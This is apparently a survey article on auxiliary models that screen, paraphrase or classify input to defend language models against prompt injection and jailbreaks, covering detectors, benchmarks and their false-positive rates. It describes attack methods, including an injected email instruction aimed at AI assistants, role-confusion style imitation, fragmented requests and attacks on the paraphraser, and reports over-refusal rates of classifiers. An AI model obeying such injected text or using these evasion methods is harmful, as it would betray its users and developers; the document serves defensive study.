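# Auxiliary models that inspect or restate input as a defence against prompt injection and jailbreaks

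## Prompt injection, jailbreaks and the place of an auxiliary model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Companies sell these models as chatbots and, increasingly, as assistants that read email, browse the web and operate other software. Text controls what the models do, and two kinds of attack exploit this. In prompt injection, someone places text in a model's input that makes the model follow instructions its user or developer did not authorise. In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt to make a model break its safety rules.

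One family of defences places an auxiliary model, usually a smaller one, in front of the protected model, which does the user's task. The auxiliary model processes the input first and either labels it or restates it. Both approaches assume that the label or restatement matches what the input would do to the protected model. A faithful check is one for which this assumption holds. The assumption often fails, partly because of how language models take in text.

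### One stream of text

The developer of an email assistant writes standing instructions for it, called the system prompt. The user adds a request, and the software then fetches the email and adds that too. The language model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, which are short fragments of text, and its basic operation is to predict the next token.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this by sending the structure of the query separately from the visitor's text, so that the database engine never treats that text as a command. A language model has no separate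 channel for instructions, and David C concludes that there may never be an equally complete fix for prompt injection.

Developers wrap each stretch of text in role tags, which mark it as coming from the system prompt, the user or a tool, and they train models to give some roles more authority than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether a model's internal representation of text reflects these tags. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to tell which tag a passage had carried. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then gave the model a conversation in which every word carried the user tag. The classifier still scored passages in the style of the model's own private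 reasoning at 85% on average as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the same classifier found the least confusion about roles, and 70% of the time where it found the most. This is a correlation, but Ye and colleagues also changed the style directly in another experiment. They had another model reword an attack that imitates a model's reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the characteristic style, and the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

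That last result matters for every defence of this kind. Two texts can mean the same thing to a human reader and have very different effects on a model. This gives reason to hope that rewording an input will disarm it, but also to distrust a second model that judges an input by its meaning, because meaning is only part of what makes the attack work.

### An email with an instruction in it

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an email from a hotel. The email confirms a two-night booking and asks the guest to send an arrival time by Friday. Near the bottom is a one-sentence instruction for AI assistants to recommend the hotel's restaurant in whatever they write.

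A good summary gives the dates and the Friday deadline. It may leave out the last sentence or mention that the email contains it. If the summary recommends the restaurant instead, the injection has worked, and the user has received the hotel's advertisement as if it were the assistant's own opinion. That does little harm, but if the assistant can also send messages or delete files, an instruction in the same place could seriously harm the user.

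The email contains two instructions. The request for an arrival time is legitimate and belongs in the summary, since the hotel addressed it to the guest. A defence that flags or strips every imperative sentence would catch the restaurant sentence and ruin the summary.

### Who attacks whom

Prompt injection is direct when the user writes the injected text, and indirect when the text arrives in outside material that the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool result. The hotel's sentence is an example of indirect injection. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) separates the attacks largely by the attacker's position and aim, and the table follows that division.

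| Attack | Who writes the text | Who is harmed | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user | Mostly the developer or operator of the application | The model drops the developer's instructions, for instance by revealing a confidential system prompt |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party who controls something the model reads | Often the user | The model carries out the third party's instruction while doing the user's task |
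| Jailbreak | The user | People whom the output helps to hurt, and the developer's reputation | The model produces output that its safety rules forbid |

Prompt injection and jailbreaks overlap. A web page can carry a jailbreak, and some developers write their safety rules into the system prompt, so a user who overrides the prompt also breaks the rules. The use of the term "prompt injection" has also drifted. The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, complains that people who had never heard of SQL injection took the term to mean putting a bad prompt into a chatbot, which is closer to a jailbreak.

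This confusion has practical consequences. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a running collection of posts, warns buyers that a detector trained on jailbreaks may catch a disguised request for a weapon recipe but miss an email with an instruction to forward the latest sales figures. That instruction is not dangerous on its face, and a manager could be entitled to give it to the same assistant in the same words. The same is true of the restaurant sentence. An auxiliary model can identify many jailbreaks largely from the content of the request. To identify injections, it also needs some information about who wrote the text and what the user wanted.

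### Where the second model stands

In these defences, text passes from a source through an auxiliary model to the protected model, which then takes an action. The source may be a person or, as in the example, a mailbox. The action may be an answer on a screen or a tool call, such as sending a message. An agent is a system that works through a task in steps using tools, and the result of each action becomes new input that follows the same route. A check that covers only the user's opening request would therefore never process the hotel's email.

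Auxiliary models differ in what they do with the text that reaches them and in whether the protected model then receives the original.

An input classifier returns a label or a score for an input and leaves the text unchanged. Given the hotel's email, it might return a high probability of injection, and the software would then block the email or warn the user. If the score is low, the protected model receives the original email, including the restaurant sentence, so an attack the classifier misses reaches the model intact.

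A paraphrasing model rewords the input or briefly states what it asks for, and the protected model receives the new text. This is meant to preserve the booking but stop the injected instruction from taking effect. But a careful paraphrase of the email would include the restaurant sentence, since it is part of the email.

The defender gives a decoy model the suspect text and a simple task whose correct result is known in advance, such as repeating the input word for word. If the text distracts the decoy from its task, the failure reveals an attack. If the decoy succeeds, the protected model receives the original text. This defence relies on language models being distractible, since a decoy that could not be distracted would detect no attacks. The decoy and the protected model must also be distractible by the same texts.

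A sanitiser removes suspect instructions from the input, so the protected model receives most of the original text. In the example, the sanitiser should cut one sentence and keep the request for an arrival time. It can fail by leaving the injection in or by cutting something the user needed, and the user may never find out about the cut.

Researchers mostly compare such systems using a few rates. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. If 100 hotels try the restaurant trick and 12 summaries recommend a restaurant, the rate is 12%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a defence wrongly flags. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks the system completes when no attack is present. These rates all depend on the attacks and tasks the testers picked.

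The protected model may ignore an instruction that the auxiliary model let through, so not every miss leads to a successful attack. A false positive rate that looks small for a chatbot can be large for an agent that reads many items in one task. If the rate is 1% per item and errors are independent, an agent that reads twenty harmless pages or emails has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

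### From the first screening prompts to agents

Five days after coining the term "prompt injection", Willison (2022) wrote in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI* that using a second model as a first-pass classifier for incoming text was already among the most common proposed defences. He objected that attackers could subvert the added layer too.

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and users got around its safety rules on the first day. On 6 December, in *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking*, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman of Aligned AI proposed having a fully separate language model evaluate each prompt before ChatGPT received it. They tested the idea with ChatGPT itself, using instructions rather than training to make it an input classifier. They told the evaluator to act as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk with a reputation for distrusting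 safety measures, and warned it that malicious hackers had written some of the prompts. They then inserted the user's text and asked for a yes or no on whether to let it through, followed by an explanation. If the answer was "no", the user would get an error message; otherwise the prompt would go to ChatGPT unchanged.

The post shows nine test prompts. The evaluator rejected seven, including several disguised requests for criminal advice, and allowed two that Armstrong and Gorman also considered harmless. They reported that the method had eliminated jailbreaking in their tests so far, but gave a 95% probability that somebody would break this exact version within a week.

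The comments under Armstrong and Gorman's post (2022) confirmed that second judgement and raised most of the later difficulties. Beth Barnes posted text that the evaluator treated as its own instructions, and it answered yes. Gorman replied that the yes was correct, since ChatGPT produced nothing dangerous when it received the same text. This was a fair point, because text that gets past the evaluator is an attack only if it also affects the protected model. Barnes then posted an example that got past the evaluator and also affected ChatGPT.

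Other readers found the evaluator too cautious. One tried four harmless prompts, including a request to retell *Beowulf* as the theme song of a television comedy, and the evaluator rejected all four. Barnes remarked that OpenAI could have achieved the same caution by changing the threshold of its own filter. Another reader had noticed that the ChatGPT website was already sending every prompt to a separate moderation model.

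Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked why the evaluator had to give its verdict before its reasoning. Armstrong agreed that the order was wrong. The evaluator's explanations, some of which had impressed its authors, came after the verdict and so could not have contributed to it. An auxiliary model's stated reasons may therefore not explain why it flagged an input. Despite these problems, Schulhoff's *Separate LLM Evaluation*, a lesson last updated in October 2024, teaches the screening prompt as a general method. It describes the method as quite successful at detecting adversarial prompts but gives no figures.

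*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, February 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. The attacker plants text where the model will later retrieve it, for example on a web page in a form that human visitors cannot see, and does not have to interact with the model directly. Greshake and colleagues noted that some systems did not apply their input filters to retrieved material, and they expected the filters to be brittle anyway. They also described how an email assistant that can both read and send messages could spread an injection from one mailbox to the next.

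Screening chat input was no longer enough, and developers had to consider every document and tool result as well. Each new permission given to a model increased the harm an attack could do. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) calls prompt injection unsolvable and argues that it gets worse when people give models tools and tell them to act independently.

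By March 2025, second models were standard enough for NIST to list both open and commercial detection systems that use a separately prompted or fine-tuned model to classify inputs or outputs. NIST lists paraphrasing separately, as a way of modifying the input, and warns of its expense and lost performance. It also warns that the detectors are themselves open to attack, and that their failures may be correlated with those of the models they monitor. If the same text defeats both models, the detector adds little protection where the monitored model needs it.

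## Classifiers that label input as safe or unsafe

An input classifier scores a piece of text, and ordinary software turns the score into a decision. Developers build some classifiers to catch requests for harmful content and others to catch injected instructions, and a classifier that does one well may be nearly useless at the other.

### From text to decision

The developer first has to choose which text to send to the classifier. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier to screen only the user's message and leaves retrieved documents to later layers of the system.

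Small classifiers accept only a short stretch of text at a time. Llama Prompt Guard 2, Meta's open detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks, accepts at most 512 tokens, which is less than a page of print. The documentation for the larger of its two versions, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, recommends splitting longer inputs into segments and scanning them in parallel.

The classifier scores each segment separately, and the software combines the scores. A single injected sentence can carry an attack, so one high-scoring segment is normally enough to flag the whole document. The chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the document, as it does with the number of items an agent handles. If the hotel attaches a 5,000-token brochure to its email, the brochure fills ten segments, and a 1% false positive rate per segment becomes nearly 10% for the whole brochure if errors are independent.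 A badly placed split can also separate an instruction from the words that show who should carry it out.

Next, the software compares the combined score with a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text, so developers usually set it according to how many false positives they can tolerate. For a jailbreak filter at the AI company Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tried many combinations of thresholds for two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits. One limit was a false-positive rate of at most 5% on single messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

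If the classifier's score is above the threshold, the software may refuse the request or pass it to a slower, more accurate classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a milder response, in which the system sends flagged biology requests from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. A user whose request is wrongly flagged then gets a weaker answer instead of no answer.

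The score can also come from a model that was not trained on attacks. *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) traces an early example, the perplexity filter, to a 2023 paper by Alon and Kamfonas. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ tokens it is $\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ln p_i\right)$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th token given the tokens before it. If the model gives every token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20. Some automated attacks search for strings of tokens that make a model break its safety rules. The results often look like gibberish and have very high perplexity, and a perplexity filter catches those. It misses fluent attacks, such as the hotel's sentence about its restaurant.

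### Harmful content and injected instructions

Llama Guard, which Meta introduced in 2023, is a language model fine-tuned to compare text with a list of harm categories and label it safe or unsafe. Developers can run it on users' requests and on the protected model's answers. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters. In August 2026, Meta's developer documentation page *Llama Prompt Guard 2* still listed Llama Guard 4 and Prompt Guard 2 as the current versions.

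For Prompt Guard 2, Meta defines a text as malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, even if the text is harmless or the attack would fail. A plainly worded request for a weapon recipe is therefore benign for Prompt Guard but unsafe for Llama Guard. Prompt Guard should label an instruction to abandon the current task and write a limerick as malicious, while Llama Guard should label it safe.

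Pai (2026) reports in *PARSE* that Llama Guard 3, a harm classifier, flagged 11.1% of plainly worded prompt injections and none of those that imitated the professional language of the surrounding documents. The camouflaged injections were substitutes for the original texts, which Pai had not kept. Llama Guard missed so many injections because they contained nothing on its list of harms.

Pai tested Llama Guard 4 by putting injections into 122 excerpts from real documents, such as company filings and medical abstracts, and giving them to an agent. Without a defence, 25.4% of the attacks succeeded and the agent completed 91.8% of its legitimate tasks. With Llama Guard 4 screening the input, attack success fell to 18.9%, but task completion fell to 64.8%. In relative terms, successful attacks fell by 26% and completed tasks by 29%. A filter that blocked documents without regard to the injections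 in them would produce roughly the same result.

Injection detectors are also poorly suited to catching harmful requests, and some deliberately exclude them. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, count every ordinary chatbot message as benign, reasoning that users are unlikely to attack themselves. A different filter would therefore have to catch a jailbreak typed into a chat window. They also suspect that some existing detectors raise too many false alarms because their developers conflated jailbreaks with injections.

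The restaurant sentence falls outside both definitions because it contains no harmful content and does not tell the assistant to abandon the summary. The first Prompt Guard had a separate "injection" label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, which would have covered the sentence. Meta dropped that label from version 2 after finding it too broad to be useful. The narrower definition makes the classifier more accurate, but that accuracy now measures how well it recognises wording that explicitly tries to override instructions. Text can redirect a model without such wording.

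### Prompt Guard 2 and PromptShield

Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Both are fine-tuned versions of DeBERTa, a family of small open models from Microsoft. Meta trained both on public collections of harmless web text, ordinary prompts and known attacks. It added injections it had generated itself and attacks from its tests of earlier versions. Meta measured performance on a private set of jailbreaks and harmless texts from sources it had not used in training.

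| Model | AUC, English | Attacks caught at 1% false positives, English | AUC, multilingual | Time per 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 0.983 | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.998 | 97.5% | 0.995 | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.995 | 88.7% | 0.942 | 19.3 ms |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. The first Prompt Guard had a nearly perfect AUC but caught only about one attack in five at a 1% false positive rate. A few harmless texts with very high scores can cause this gap, because the threshold must be above most of them. Meta credits the improvement in version 2 to an extra training penalty that discourages overfitting to the harmless examples.

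The 97.5% figure is for jailbreaks. For agents, Meta used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which tool results contain injections. With a 3% loss of utility, the larger model prevented 81.2% of the attacks and the smaller one 78.4%, while the best competing detector, ProtectAI's, prevented 22.2%. *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports attack success rates of 3.3% with Prompt Guard 2 and 13.7% with ProtectAI's detector. Together, these figures imply that only about 17.6% of the attacks succeeded without a detector.

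Meta distributes Prompt Guard 2 as part of LlamaFirewall, an open-source framework for protecting agents. The Hacker News' *Meta Launches LlamaFirewall Framework* (2025) lists two other parts: Agent Alignment Checks, which inspects an agent's reasoning for signs that an attacker has changed its goal, and CodeShield, which looks for insecure code in the agent's output. The combination makes sense because Prompt Guard defines attacks narrowly, and an injection that never mentions earlier instructions may still show up in the agent's reasoning. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) describes the framework as a final layer of defence, needed because no deterministic solution exists.

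PromptShield is a benchmark and a detector. Jacob and colleagues limited the false positive rate to 0.1%, a stricter limit than Meta's, because harmless traffic usually far outnumbers attacks. They collected ordinary chat messages and application prompts that combine a developer's instructions with outside data. They used published templates to add injections to some of the application prompts, and also included attacks written by people. At the 0.1% limit, their detector caught 65.3% of the injections, while the first Prompt Guard caught 9.4%.

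This comparison favours PromptShield somewhat, since Jacob and colleagues trained it on one part of the same benchmark. PromptShield still missed a third of the attacks. The benchmark also leaves out tool calls and multi-turn conversations, where much of the danger to agents lies. Jacob and colleagues found that larger models and carefully selected training data both help.

Prompt Guard also did poorly in another group's test. *PIShield* (2025), which proposes a rival detector, tested it against eight kinds of injection on several datasets and found that it did not detect them effectively across the range of thresholds tried.

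### Over-defence

In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) use "over-defence" for a detector's tendency to flag harmless text because it contains words common in attacks. They gave ProtectAI's detector the kind of question a programmer might reasonably ask, about whether to ignore a program's warning, and it flagged the question as an injection. An extremely large share of the detector's attention weight, a measure of how much each word contributes to the computation, fell on "ignore".

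NotInject, a test of 339 harmless sentences, measures over-defence. The sentences contain words that rank much higher by frequency in collections of attacks than in collections of ordinary prompts. A language model and three human reviewers narrowed the list of these words. The same model then wrote 113 harmless sentences containing one of the words, 113 containing two and 113 containing three, and the researchers checked them by hand.

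Four open detectors, including the first Prompt Guard and ProtectAI's, scored below 60% on NotInject. Li and Liu compare this with the 50% expected from guessing. Since every text in NotInject is harmless, each detector had a false positive rate above 40%, though the texts were chosen to provoke false positives.

Their remedy is a detector, also based on DeBERTa, first named InjecGuard and later PIGuard. They trained it on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections from 20 public datasets, plus a few hundred extra examples in neglected formats such as spreadsheets and log files. Then they gave the trained model every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so any token the model flagged revealed a bias. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless texts around the flagged tokens and added these to the training data. The final detector's accuracy averaged more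 than 83% across ordinary harmless texts, attacks and NotInject. Li and Liu report that this is 30.8% better than the best previous open detector.

This method requires no examples from NotInject, so its score on NotInject is more informative. But Li and Liu wrote the corrective texts in much the same way as they had written the test, so some of the gain may be specific to short sentences of that kind.

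Later results show that a good NotInject score means little by itself, because NotInject measures one cause of false alarms and others can matter more. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) breaks down false positives on NotInject by the number of attack-related words. The Granite guard model wrongly flagged 1.77% of the texts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. Llama Guard 3 flagged one text in the whole set, and Llama Guard 4 flagged three. But Llama Guard scores texts for harmful content, so the word "ignore" is unlikely to trigger it. It also caught almost no injections in Pai's tests, and Llama Guard 4's false alarms there made the agent lose more than a quarter of its work on professional documents.

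### Unfamiliar text and other languages

Developers often test a detector on texts that resemble its training data, but the inputs it receives in use are not matched to that data. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, discusses PromptSentinel-X, a classifier with 98.5% accuracy on 465 test records, and attributes such figures to training and test sets that match because of how they were built.

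One detector in Munirathinam's own software, a statistical method that looks for abrupt changes in writing style, had a perfect F1 score on a synthetic benchmark from the same project. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct.) On 50 new business documents, 30 of which contained reworded injections, it caught none, so its F1 score was zero. That test was small and the method is unusual, but a larger test, on 8,276 attacks from three public benchmarks, found a similar weakness in the software's hand-written patterns. They caught about 92% of attacks that explicitly override instructions but only 35–45% of subtler indirect injections.

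Company benchmarks raise the same difficulty. Wu and Maslowski note that Sentinel, a detector from the firm Qualifire, scores 97.6% on Qualifire's own benchmark, compared with 65.2% for ProtectAI's detector. It is hard to tell how much of that difference would remain on other data. Meta recommends fine-tuning Prompt Guard on text from the application it will protect, for much the same reason.

A change of language can affect a classifier's accuracy as much as a change of topic. Meta tested Prompt Guard 2 on eight languages, including Hindi and Thai. The larger model, which was built on a multilingual base, had almost the same AUC as on English, but the AUC of the smaller model, which was not, fell from 0.995 to 0.942. Meta gives no multilingual detection rate at 1% false positives. At that rate, the first Prompt Guard caught only 21.2% of English attacks despite an AUC of 0.987, so the smaller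 model may miss most non-English attacks at a strict threshold. Meta suggests using it mainly for English text.

### Prompted judges and a courtroom

In 2022, Armstrong and Gorman tried an evaluator that needed instructions but no special training. Wu and Maslowski measured how much such an evaluator depends on the model behind it by giving the same instructions to three small models. They tested each model on 5,000 injections from LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people attacked an email assistant, and on 330 texts from NotInject.

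Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 caught 95.7% of the attacks but wrongly flagged 41.5% of the harmless texts. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini caught only 17.4% of the attacks but wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless texts. Wu and Maslowski refined the instructions on Gemma and then reused them unchanged, which may account for part of the gap.

CourtGuard replaces the single judge with three models. One argues that the text is an injection, another argues that it is harmless, and a third decides after receiving both arguments. With Gemma, false positives on NotInject fell to 26.4%, but detection also fell, to 73.8%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, false positives fell by four percentage points, but detection fell from 59.8% to 14.9%. Only Phi detected more attacks with this setup than as a single judge, and it still missed about three in four.

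Averaged over the three models, the debate lowered detection by 19.5 points and false positives by 6.4 points. Barnes remarked of Armstrong and Gorman's evaluator that a different threshold would have achieved the same caution, and this may apply here too. Wu and Maslowski observe that the single judge often commits to a verdict in its opening words. They suspect this helps because the model can use associations from its training that it would not spell out in an argument. The debate is also slow. Running a language model locally as a classifier can take several seconds, while Sentinel takes about 0.02 seconds.

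### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are harm classifiers with a narrower purpose than Llama Guard's. They protect against universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to most of the dangerous questions in a field such as chemical or biological weapons. They are named after a "constitution", a written list of what the classifier should block and allow. The example in Sharma and colleagues' paper lists acquiring restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining the properties of household chemicals as harmless.

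A language model without safety training uses the list to write harmful and harmless requests and answers. Sharma and colleagues then multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques, and have a model invent further attacks. They add a large amount of ordinary harmless text and fine-tune a language model on the combined data. When a new danger appears, they can edit the list and generate new data without waiting for attackers to supply examples.

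The first system had one classifier for inputs and another for outputs, both derived from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An estimated 183 active participants attacked it for more than 3,000 hours, with up to $15,000 on offer for a jailbreak. None got answers to all ten target questions that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. However, the system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions one universal jailbreak that participants in a bug bounty found against the first generation.

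Sharma and colleagues used a sample of the participants' prompts to measure what each part contributed. With only its safety training, the model answered about 14% of them. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and then adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. Most of the benefit on these prompts therefore came from screening the input, although many participants had written their attacks with the classifiers in mind.

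A version that needed less compute, derived from Claude 3.5 Haiku and covering chemical weapons, made the idea practical. It cut the success rate of a large set of automated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, but raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues also tested three ways of prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as a judge, one of which included 32 worked examples. All three used more compute and refused more ordinary requests than the trained classifiers.

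Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two ways around the 2025 design. Attackers could scatter fragments of a request through harmless material and have the protected model put them together, or they could make the model answer in a code that looked harmless unless read alongside the question. These attacks can also make the model's answers worse. On a test of graduate-level science, two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. This difference is worrying because it suggests that attackers could find versions that do less damage.

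Their solution was an exchange classifier, which scores the model's answer together with the input as the answer appears. An input classifier has little to detect when a harmful request is scattered in fragments, but the model puts the fragments together as it responds. The change implies that some inputs can't be reliably labelled in advance, because the harm shows only in the protected model's response.

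An exchange classifier takes a lot of compute, so Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of it to screen all traffic and pass on about 10%. In the final system, they replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the protected model's internal activations. The model already computes these activations, so the probe adds almost no compute. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier derived from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then combines the two scores.

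| System | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Computing cost, relative to first row | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe with external classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves a lot of computing, with a total overhead that Anthropic puts at about 1%. The improvements in refusals and robustness are less certain. Anthropic advertises an 87% fall in refusals, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%, but the fall is only about a third when measured against the separate classifiers in the table, which refused 0.073%. At the old vulnerability rate, testers would have made about four discoveries in 198,000 queries. They made one, which is encouraging, but the numbers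 are small. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks against the two-stage cascade, with considerable effort and automated tools.

The probe may be the most important change. On jailbreak attempts, its scores were less correlated with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores were with each other. This matters because NIST warns that a detector may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors. A second text classifier trained on the same data tends to repeat the first one's mistakes. A probe uses activations inside the protected model, which give it some information about how the input affects that model, while an external classifier has only the text. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

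*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocks one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. This is weak evidence of how well it would block new techniques. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In August it rewrote the constitution, the classifier's written rules, to describe harmless uses in more detail. It then retrained the classifier and reduced the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) adds that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

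The August classifier still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, along with some other requests that Anthropic considers very likely benign. Anthropic includes these as a safety margin, so some of the remaining false positives are deliberate.

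## Paraphrasing the input or stating its intent

A second model can restate the input rather than only label it, as a classifier does. A defender can use the restatement in two ways. The defender can give the protected model a paraphrase in place of the original, hoping to break attacks that depend on exact wording. Or the defender can have the second model state what the input asks for, and judge that statement instead of the original, which may be long or disguised. If the statement passes, the protected model still receives the original.

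A paraphrase that replaces the input has to keep everything the user needs, including details such as the deadline in an email. A statement of intent can omit nearly all of this information, but it must include whatever the protected model would act on.

### The first experiments

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, took the idea of paraphrasing prompts from image recognition, where some defences encode and rebuild a picture to try to remove the attacker's changes. They tested it against GCG, an automated attack that searches for gibberish strings, and added a 20-token string to each harmful request. The GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT paraphrased each prompt in at most 100 tokens, and the protected model received only the paraphrase.

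| Protected model | Success of harmful request alone | With the added string | With the string, after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% |

Paraphrasing did little beyond removing the effect of the adversarial string. Vicuna already refused most plainly worded harmful requests, so it was nearly safe without the string. Alpaca complied with almost all of them, so a clean paraphrase was still enough to make it comply. Its small improvement came from ChatGPT, the paraphraser, which sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful prompt, so Alpaca received the refusal instead. Jain and colleagues count this as a possible second benefit, since an attack must also get past the paraphraser's safety training.

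Paraphrasing lowered performance on ordinary prompts from AlpacaEval, a test of answer quality, by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Part of the loss may have occurred because ChatGPT occasionally answered a prompt it had been told to paraphrase. Vicuna received the answer as if it were the user's message and thanked the user for the information. To limit the loss, Jain and colleagues suggest paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector has flagged. A false alarm then gives the user a slightly worse answer instead of a refusal, much as Anthropic's rerouting of flagged biology questions does.

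Jain and colleagues also attacked the paraphraser. They used Llama 2 as the paraphraser and, with full access to its parameters, found an input that made it return all ten tokens of a chosen attack string. An attacker could first find a string that works on the protected model, then find an input that makes the paraphraser write that string. Jain and colleagues thought this would be much harder if the paraphraser's parameters and instructions were secret.

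### Odd tokens and plain language

A GCG string depends on particular tokens in a particular order, which a paraphraser is unlikely to reproduce. A fluent attack works through a story, a role or a direct order, and a good paraphrase keeps these because they are part of the text's meaning.

Yang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LightDefense*, compared their own defence with paraphrasing. On Vicuna, paraphrasing cut the success rate of GCG from 100% to 20%. The success rate fell only from 88% to 70% for AutoDAN, which automatically refines readable jailbreaks, and stayed at 100% for DeepInception, which sets the request in a fictional scene. The share of harmless prompts that Vicuna answered fell from 97.8% to 95.3%.

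PAIR, in which an attacking model keeps revising a readable prompt until it works, is an exception to the pattern in their results. Its success rate fell from 88% to 26%. A prompt found by trial and error may only just work on the model it was found on, so almost any rewording could break it. In experiments from the year before, PAIR recovered much of its success when it could also test its prompts against the paraphraser, which supports this explanation.

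Rewording can stop a fluent attack from working if the attack depends on style as well as meaning. Ye and colleagues showed this by removing the reasoning style from an attack, but they knew which feature to remove. A general paraphraser doesn't target a specific feature, so it may keep the one the attack depends on.

The odd strings also have some meaning. In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) had Vicuna paraphrase 100 prompts that ended in GCG strings. The string disappeared in 17 of the paraphrases and became a readable instruction in the other 83, for instance about the tone or format of the answer. To test whether the paraphrases captured what the strings meant, they showed people two paraphrases and the answer that one of the original prompts had produced. People matched the answer to the right paraphrase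 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

So the paraphraser had often recovered a real effect of the string on the model. Most of the attacks still failed after paraphrasing, perhaps because a request for a cheerful tone does little to overcome a refusal when it is written out in English.

### Paraphrasing outside text and rewriting queries

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) extends the method from jailbreaks to prompt injection. The model paraphrases only the outside data and leaves the user's instruction unchanged. Many injections first appear to end the original task, then give a new instruction, then supply data for it. Paraphrasing could scramble that order, but the hotel's sentence about its restaurant doesn't have this structure.

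In this version the protected model also does the paraphrasing. It therefore processes the injected instruction once while paraphrasing and may follow it then.

The paraphrasing prompt in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024), a collection of attacks and defences for agents, tells the model to maintain the original meaning. A model that follows this instruction will preserve any injection written in plain language. ASB also includes a looser defence, dynamic prompt rewriting, in which a model revises the user's input to prevent misuse, fit the intended task and agree with the earlier conversation. This model is allowed to remove an attack, but it can also change what the user asked for.

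*Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions* (2024) tests a cheaper model that rewrites queries as one layer of defence against users who try to extract confidential text from a prompt. For the general technique, it cites *Query Rewriting via Large Language Models* (Liu and Mozafari, 2024), which is about speeding up SQL database queries, not security. Liu and Mozafari's system made 22 of 99 benchmark queries more than twice as fast.

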